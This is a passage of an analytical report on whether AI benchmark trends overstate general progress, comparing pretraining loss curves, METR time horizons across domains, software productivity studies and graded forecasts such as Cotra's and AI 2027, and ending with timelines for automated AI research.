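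Anthropic's curve also steepens, though less. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.02 a year. An internal model had reached 0.225 by November, a drop of about 0.04 a year since April. This comparison somewhat overstates the recent rate, because internal models appear on the chart before they would reach customers.

Faster progress in pretraining is evidence that targeted reinforcement learning doesn't explain all recent gains. In the small model, faster pretraining progress would raise g, the progress that all domains share. If g rose from 5 points a year to 10, the index would gain 18.6 points a year and the forecaster's mix of work would gain 14.4. The gap would still be 4.2 points a year, but the index would overstate progress on that mix by 29% instead of 45%.

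However, OpenAI measured loss on text from its own code base. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that Anthropic's measurements also use the company's own code. Both curves therefore track prediction in a targeted domain. Developers can target pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and Raschka lists deciding how much code to include in the training data among the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. Adding code could lower the loss on a code base without making the model better at law. Measuring loss on a fixed collection of legal, medical and everyday writing would help to show how much of the acceleration is general.

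Capability indices also give reason for caution. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching break in trend. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.141 lower than o3's. At the rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, this should be worth about 50 points on Anthropic's index, but Astra scores 176.4, only about 27 points higher than o3. Reinforcement learning should have pushed the gap above 50. The rate comes from a single pair of models, so it may be wrong. It is also possible that much of the recent fall in loss is specific to code.

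Kinniment and her colleagues suggest that their hypothesis about output tokens explains this mismatch. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models first improved mainly by using tokens better, which raised the indices while loss stayed nearly flat. More recently, they improved more through pretraining. The index could then rise steadily even as the cause of the improvement changed. If so, forecasters can't assume that a point gained in 2026 is spread across domains in the same way as one gained in 2024.

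The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research. That date is close to the bend in the curve. In this account, OpenAI was catching up, and several larger training runs followed quickly once it had solved its problems. gw does not claim to know this, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

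A later observation from METR fits this account. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, the two companies' accelerations differ partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI was catching up, extending the line at 0.156 a year would be a mistake.

Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to them can raise the loss per token without making the model worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early part of the curve could look too flat and the later acceleration too sharp. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with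 o3 would be unaffected as long as both use the same tokenizer.

The dates when each developer sped up aren't enough to isolate what reinforcement learning added. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's index trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suggests that both cases reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. But Anthropic's pretraining also improved around the time of its speedup, with loss falling from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026, so the timing alone can't show whether reinforcement learning or better pretraining produced its faster trend.

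## How rates of progress differ between domains

If targeted reinforcement learning caused the speed-up that began in 2024, progress should have accelerated most in maths and code and least in domains where programs can't grade the answers. Comparing domains also helps forecasters whatever the cause, because a domain that improves more slowly than the headline trend falls further behind it every year.

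### Which measures sped up in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of AI progress on four measures of ability. Two of these, Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizon, already existed. Epoch put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. It built the other two measures from existing tests, one from several maths benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, the programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

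The team fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. The second used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, and the third was either a straight line or a line with one bend, whichever fit the data better. The other five steepen over time. The mildest adds a slow logarithmic bend, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

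A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the capability index, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error on models released in the following six months. Then it added one more data point and repeated this. It also checked whether the curves' ranking changed when it left out individual data points, or when it counted all the main releases from three developers instead of only the models that set records.

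On the capability index, the time horizon and the maths index, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that steepen over time predicted nearly as well, so the study gives much better evidence that progress sped up than of how it will continue. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

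We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning sped up progress only in the domains it targeted. But Epoch could have missed a moderate acceleration on WeirdML, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and it warns that such a short record gives little statistical power to detect a change of pace.

The three measures that did speed up are also less independent than they look. METR's tasks are mostly software, and the maths index uses FrontierMath and a mock AIME, which also feed into the general index. Epoch points out that all three rely heavily on programming and maths, and that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check. Testing this would require benchmarks from other fields that cover several years of models, and Epoch names the shortage of such benchmarks as the main limit on its analysis.

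The size and date of the speed-up depend on the measure. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared growth before and after an estimated break point. The best score on the capability index grew 90% faster from April 2024, and METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. The break in the index came five months before o1, the first reasoning model. Break dates are imprecise, and Epoch says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. Still, the early date leaves room for other causes, including the change in benchmarks that Lewis described.

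### Measuring ability in human working time

Forecasters need a common unit to compare rates of progress across domains. Points on a maths test can't be compared with points on a driving test, but an hour of human work means roughly the same thing in most jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon for this reason.

METR starts by timing people. The version of its test that it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. Skilled professionals typically make about four attempts at a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. Each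 AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β log₂(h / t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of one hour should complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes.

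The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and the model usually finishes much faster. It also averages over uneven performance across software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

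### Horizons outside software

METR's first study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the analysis to nine benchmarks with published scores and to Tesla's self-driving software. Its results are old, but it remains the broadest comparison of this kind.

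| Domain | Time horizon of the best models | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and code | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Different method, not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Unknown |

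The time horizon on the mock AIME doubled about every three months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. The horizon for computer use was about two years behind those for maths and code but seemed to be growing at a similar pace.

One possible reason for the delay is that models were bad at aiming a mouse. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark where models use a computer by looking at its screen, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. If that was the main obstacle, improving this one skill could have let models use much of the ability they already had. But METR notes that models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text.

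The estimated growth rate for computer use depends heavily on an assumed slope, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it could not estimate the slope and used the 0.6 from its own tasks. Suppose a benchmark consists of tasks of equal length, and the best score rises from 20% to 50%. That rise means the time horizon has doubled 2.3 times if the slope is 0.6, but only 1.2 times if it is 1.2. METR found this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the true slope was well above 0.6 and assuming 0.6 made progress look faster than it was.

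In some domains, longer tasks aren't much harder for models, so a time horizon has little meaning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos lasting half an hour to an hour. A question about a long video may still need only two or three scenes. Similarly, o1's success at freelance programming jobs had no significant relation to what the jobs paid, although pay should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR says it cannot explain this.

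The domains compared are also an unusual selection. METR observes that the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks test hardly any key skills from either. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. If they avoid fields where progress looks hopeless, the fields with published trends will be the ones improving quickly.

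### A delay or a lasting gap

In the long run, whether a weak domain improves as fast as a strong one matters more than how far behind it is. Suppose the best models can do 100-minute tasks in software but only 2-minute tasks in computer use. Computer use needs a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings, to reach 100 minutes. At one doubling every four months, that takes about 23 months. At 0.6 doublings a year, the rate METR found for self-driving, it takes more than nine years.

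Software will have improved in the meantime. If both domains double every four months, the gap stays at 50-fold and computer use stays 23 months behind. If software doubles every four months but computer use doubles only every 20 months, the gap grows about fivefold each year and the delay lengthens by almost ten months.

In the small model of overstatement, these two cases produce different errors. If the delay is constant, a forecaster who applies software's growth rate to computer use gets the rate right but wrongly assumes computer use has already reached software's level, so every predicted date is about two years too early. If computer use is improving more slowly, the error grows with the length of the forecast.

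There appears to be no newer measurement on the same scale that would show which of these happened to computer use. In January 2026, METR still gave the figure of 40 to 100 times. Starting from 2 minutes in March 2025, the horizon would have reached about an hour by November 2026 if it had doubled steadily every four months, but only about 4 minutes at the self-driving rate.

METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. That is far below its time horizon for software tasks, but one measurement isn't enough to estimate how fast AI is improving at physical work.

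Tesla's slow rate of progress is a poor guide to how language models will do in neglected domains, because driving requires a different kind of system and far higher reliability than 50%, and METR used a separate method to measure it. Tesla's progress does show that an AI product can improve exponentially, with a large company working on it, and still have a doubling time several times as long as that of models on maths contests.

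The cause of a delay affects how long it will last. If computer use was behind because developers were late to build practice environments for it, it could catch up once they built them, and their spending on browser and office environments, which Patel described, would help. Tasks too small or too varied to train on could not catch up this way, and they would keep improving more slowly if transfer is low.

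### How much the software trend can support

METR's chart has strongly influenced forecasts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, as calling it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs. In January 2026, METR published a list of the chart's limitations, written by one of the chart's main authors because readers were treating the numbers as more precise than they are.

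Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval is too wide to tell whether the true figure was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, but a 10% or 20% lead still means little.

A time horizon of several hours doesn't mean that people can hand every shorter task to a model. The test tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and require no knowledge of a particular company or code base. Some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. To measure a horizon at 99% reliability, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, and far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors.

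Karpathy's point that almost any benchmark is open to RLVR applies to METR's tasks too. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build tasks that are more realistic than the ones developers train on, which the author says is hard.

Few tasks support the most recent part of the trend. Only 14 of the roughly 170 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of the best 2025 models fell. Most tasks of that length involved cybersecurity or machine learning, so a developer could have moved the trend by improving its models in those fields alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours and none of the six lasting two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes.

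METR (2026) enlarged the test in January but acknowledged that it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. From May, METR labelled every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Many of the longest tasks also lack recorded human completion times, so their lengths are estimated. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Forecasters disagree most about this part of the trend. According to a METR publication, changing the AI Futures Project's assumption about how quickly the doublings will speed up can move its forecast for the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

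Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined a different assumption in METR's curve, that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead estimated the relationship from the data, which improved predictions of held-out results. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

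Models crossed this easy stretch around the time reasoning models arrived. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes, and by early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour. Some of the speed-up in METR's chart around that time may therefore come from the choice of tasks. That choice can't account for the whole recent trend, because horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

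*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) supports METR's view that the rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. The reanalysis added the uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

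An error that makes every task look 30% too short doesn't affect the doubling time, because it changes all the horizons by the same proportion. An error that varies with task length would distort it. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to its best engineers, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the real doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

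### Figures from autumn 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's new set of tasks in November 2026. The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doublings have therefore continued well past the point where the old test became unreliable.

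This rate applies to tasks that a program can grade. Models perform poorly on METR's new judgement tasks, such as designing an AI evaluation, but there are no earlier results to compare with, so METR will need to repeat the tests to find a trend. If models design no useful evaluations in 2026 but good ones in 2028, progress in judgement will have been delayed.

Progress on broad indices may have sped up again. The main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR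 considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup lies outside software.

Internal company data suggest a gap even within AI research, a field developers target heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's staff use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and settings may differ.

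*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam converted models' capability index scores into predicted time horizons and compared them with the companies' own data on the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon, about 12 minutes on Naam's figures, also grew much more slowly between June and October than the predictions implied. If that continues, progress on real research will follow a slower trend than the benchmarks, not the same trend after a delay.

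However, Naam compared real work with a conversion from index scores, not with METR's own measurements of those models. Staff may also give agents some tasks that are impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would fall by a little over half if a tenth of the tasks were impossible. If 19% were impossible, it would fall about thirtyfold, because the model would have to solve nearly all the others to reach 80%. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive to this problem, so the gap between two and a half hours and a working week is the more informative of the two comparisons.

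## Practical work and past forecasts as a check on the trends

The work people produce with AI provides a check on benchmark trends that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. Software is the natural place to start, because AI companies target programming more heavily than almost any other work and programmers leave a detailed record of what they do. If high scores lead to more output in any field, they should do so in software.

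### From code to finished software

Programmers save their work in small batches called commits. They combine commits into pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews, and then package the program into a release for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, so the economists compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

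The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. A release needs more than code. Somebody has to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the launch, and those steps still take human time. Demirer and colleagues describe each stage with a standard formula from economics. In a simplified version, where both inputs count equally, it is:

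Y = [(X^ρ + H^ρ) / 2]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

X is the work arriving from the previous stage, H is the human effort at this stage, and Y is the output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The economists estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If X rises from 1 to 2.8 while H stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it no further than 1.26. If code could fully replace human effort, Y would reach 1.9. (This is the generalised mean that Fourati applied to AI abilities, with p = −3, so the scarcer input counts for much more.)

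A model could therefore be as good at coding as its benchmark scores imply and still add little to the number of releases, so the 30% figure is not evidence that the scores are inflated. To predict output, a forecaster has to know how the rest of the work gets done.

Some of the bottleneck may still come from the models. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study of 718 firms, also found that gains in coding only partly reached software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Targeted training could be part of the reason, because test suites reward code that runs, while reviewers also care whether colleagues can understand and maintain it.

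Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fail to attract even a modest audience. This could be because the additional apps are poor or because people need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

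MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) predicts that better AI will ease the human bottlenecks. If models learn to review code reliably, releases could rise quickly without a comparable jump in coding benchmarks.

### How slow adoption looks the same

Even where nothing limits the gain, it can take a long time to appear. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase, but the rise took ten months.

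The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching nearly double its original level after nine months. A study that stopped after the first month would have found a small effect.

Suppose that AI eventually doubles each developer's output, that the gain builds evenly over their first nine months of use, and that a tenth of developers start each month. Total output will have risen by less than 7% after three months and by about 77% after a year, with no change in the AI model. Someone who saw only the three-month figure could easily conclude that the benchmarks were misleading. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports a similarly small real-world gain, estimating that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

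Part of the doubling at the company came from changes that affected everyone there. The main estimate by He and colleagues of the multiple due to AI is 1.46. Their estimates of the average effect of adoption vary more. The basic method gives 42%, while two methods that compare users only with colleagues who had not yet started give 14% and 18%. Those two methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

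The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that reverted earlier changes did not rise. But reverts are a crude measure of quality, and human review also declined. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Spending on the main coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856 per developer a month.

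This company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on use and managers who wanted it to work, but the gains were still uneven. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by about 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, old code tends to depend on undocumented local knowledge, which METR's self-contained test tasks don't require.

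Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. If adoption is slow, output will eventually catch up with ability on its own, but a bottleneck will remain until somebody reorganises the work or a model learns the missing step.

### Tests that imitate whole jobs

Some newer benchmarks try to cover more of the work that people pay for. *GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. The best model scores 12%, and nearly every model scores exactly zero in finance and law.

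These scores are low largely because the team wanted tasks that current models solve less than a fifth of the time, so the 12% doesn't measure the share of professional work that AI can do. The zeros also don't show that models are worse at law than at chip design, since the lawyers may simply have written harder tasks.

Comparisons between models within a field are more informative, and they show spikes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads in materials science and AI research tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology and, narrowly, in software engineering. Models from the same family sometimes have very similar spikes, which suggests that they come from how a company trains its models and not from chance. Some weaknesses are artificial, because safety filters stop some models from answering questions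 in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain Carbon's lead in biology.

GDPx may also soon stop being independent of training. Kan and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in specialised benchmarks to startups that build practice environments for reinforcement learning. If the same companies supply both the environments and the benchmarks, targeted domains will make up a large share of even the broad benchmarks.

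The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects instead of separate exercises. In *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe writes that AI can now finish entire remote-work projects unassisted. That is an advance on answering questions, but a forecaster also needs to know what proportion of projects AI finishes, and in which trades.

Freelance markets offer a less direct check. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. But clients' spending reflects what they want to buy, and AI can raise it by creating new work or lower it by replacing freelancers.

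### Where an expert user finds the gaps

Ethan Mollick's hands-on tests of Claude Fable 5.2 give a better idea of what kind of ability the model lacks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main gaps he finds.

Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched all 35 major works on the syllabus and built a website that he thought would have taken people months. He found no major errors in it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. When the model explained why certain poems worked, it didn't consider what Auden had written about them. It didn't notice any of these problems itself,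 but it fixed each one within minutes of Mollick pointing it out.

The business test was less conclusive. Mollick asked the model for a company that would earn $20,000 a year and need 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter telling equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. But he worried that the business would take people's money without giving them something good in return, so he stopped before the launch and never found out whether the model could run it.

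If Mollick is right, the remaining weaknesses are in taste, judgement and noticing one's own mistakes, which are hard to score automatically. We would expect these weaknesses from training that favours checkable answers. But this is one user's experience, and he admits that he can't always tell whether the model lacks taste or the request was vague. The tests also don't show how fast these abilities are improving. A model that now needs two rounds of feedback on a website may have needed ten a year earlier.

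Mollick also describes a success on a task that developers are unlikely to have trained on directly. He asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and he knew of no public instructions for doing so. The model worked out from the keyboard's software how to light each key and detect movements of the knob and joystick, then wrote six games that worked on the first try. This suggests that programming skill carries over to unfamiliar devices, but it is much weaker evidence about event planning or literary taste.

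### Forecasts that have come due

If benchmark trends exaggerate general improvement, people who relied on them should have predicted too much progress, especially outside maths and code. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made unusually clear forecasts in January 2026. For each of five areas, she named an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she scored the forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

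| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film fit for a festival: not yet, but possible this year |
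| Designing games | Write a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Write an excellent ten-hour text adventure: clearly not |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: done in spirit |

Cotra's probabilities implied that about five milestones would be met by the end of December (she gave five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance). By mid-August, four had been met on a generous count. She judged that maths was well ahead of her predictions, games somewhat ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

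The errors ran in the same direction in several areas but were largest in maths, as the small model of overstatement predicts if transfer is partial. Progress in untargeted domains was not disappointing, but it was slower than in the targeted one. Ten tasks can't establish much more than that, especially when several of the verdicts are matters of opinion. For instance, nobody had publicly documented an AI organising a birthday party, although every component seemed to be in place. Cotra suspects that an AI may already be able to do it, but that the trouble and expense would be more than a party is worth.

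She also admits that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. A more representative sample would include more jobs where much of the difficulty is finding out what the client wants. Progress on those jobs could be slower than any row of her table suggests.

Cotra's forecast for software missed by more. She had predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra later reached about a working week on METR's new tasks, so her first forecast was too low, but the revised one could turn out too high.

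Forecasters had overestimated software progress before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably good arguments for expecting a horizon of about eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. Heavy targeting therefore does not guarantee sudden gains, even on easily checked programming tasks.

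*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2025 to 2027, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% average combines measures with very different results. According to a comment quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts, benchmark scores and data centre construction account for most of it. The evidence that benchmarks have run ahead of practical work is mixed. AI's boost to productivity was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, but revenue was at 80% of its predicted level at the time, and one of the forecasters replied that it had since exceeded that level.

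Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. By his figures, revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers evidently value what they are buying, but revenue can still come mostly from targeted work. By April 2026, Anthropic's coding agent alone was earning over $2.5 billion a year, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

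### Forecasting skills that are hard to check

The AI Futures Project now treats coding and judgement separately. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) first estimates when AI will automate coding, and then when it will automate "research taste", the ability to tell which research is worth doing. The model originally put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did.

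At first, the coding forecast depended on METR's time horizon. The difficulty is that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company dismiss its programmers, or whether any would. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added forecasts based on revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 keeps doubling at a constant rate:

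months to full automation = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at full automation, and d is the doubling time in months. With Daniel Kokotajlo's values of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, uplift reaches U in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028.

Today's uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in April 2026. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Using 4 instead of 2 in the formula shortens the wait to 13 months, and using 1.2 lengthens it to 33. The doubling time matters just as much, and it comes mainly from the same staff surveys. Uplift measures real work, but estimates based on people's impressions may be no more reliable than a benchmark.

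In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, and the group concluded that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would do better to rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

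Research taste is the weak point of this forecast. One of the group's methods projects taste in a straight line at the recent pace of AI progress, and gives a date of July or September 2027. That is reasonable if taste improves along with everything else, but the line is too steep if targeted training produced much of the recent progress and transfers poorly to judgement. METR's finding in November that models designed no useful AI evaluations is a reason for doubt, but a single result can't show how fast taste is improving.

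The group's other methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. These methods all rely on evidence about AI research, mostly from the companies that do it, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if their evidence were independent. Lifland and colleagues also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For that to happen, automation would have to extend from research to every other office job, either because the skills transfer or because automated researchers find better ways to train models.

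In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman researchers. For that to happen, developers would have to find a way to reward research taste, or the models would have to acquire it from practice on tasks that developers can grade.

### Allowing for spikes in a forecast

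A forecaster can keep separate trends for separate kinds of work, as Cotra did, and avoid using progress in maths to predict when AI will plan weddings. In the small model, targeted domains gained 15 points a year and others gained 8. Someone who knew both rates could weight them by their share of the work and get the right answer, 9.4, instead of the index's 13.6. The rate for neglected domains is hard to estimate because few tests of them have a long record.

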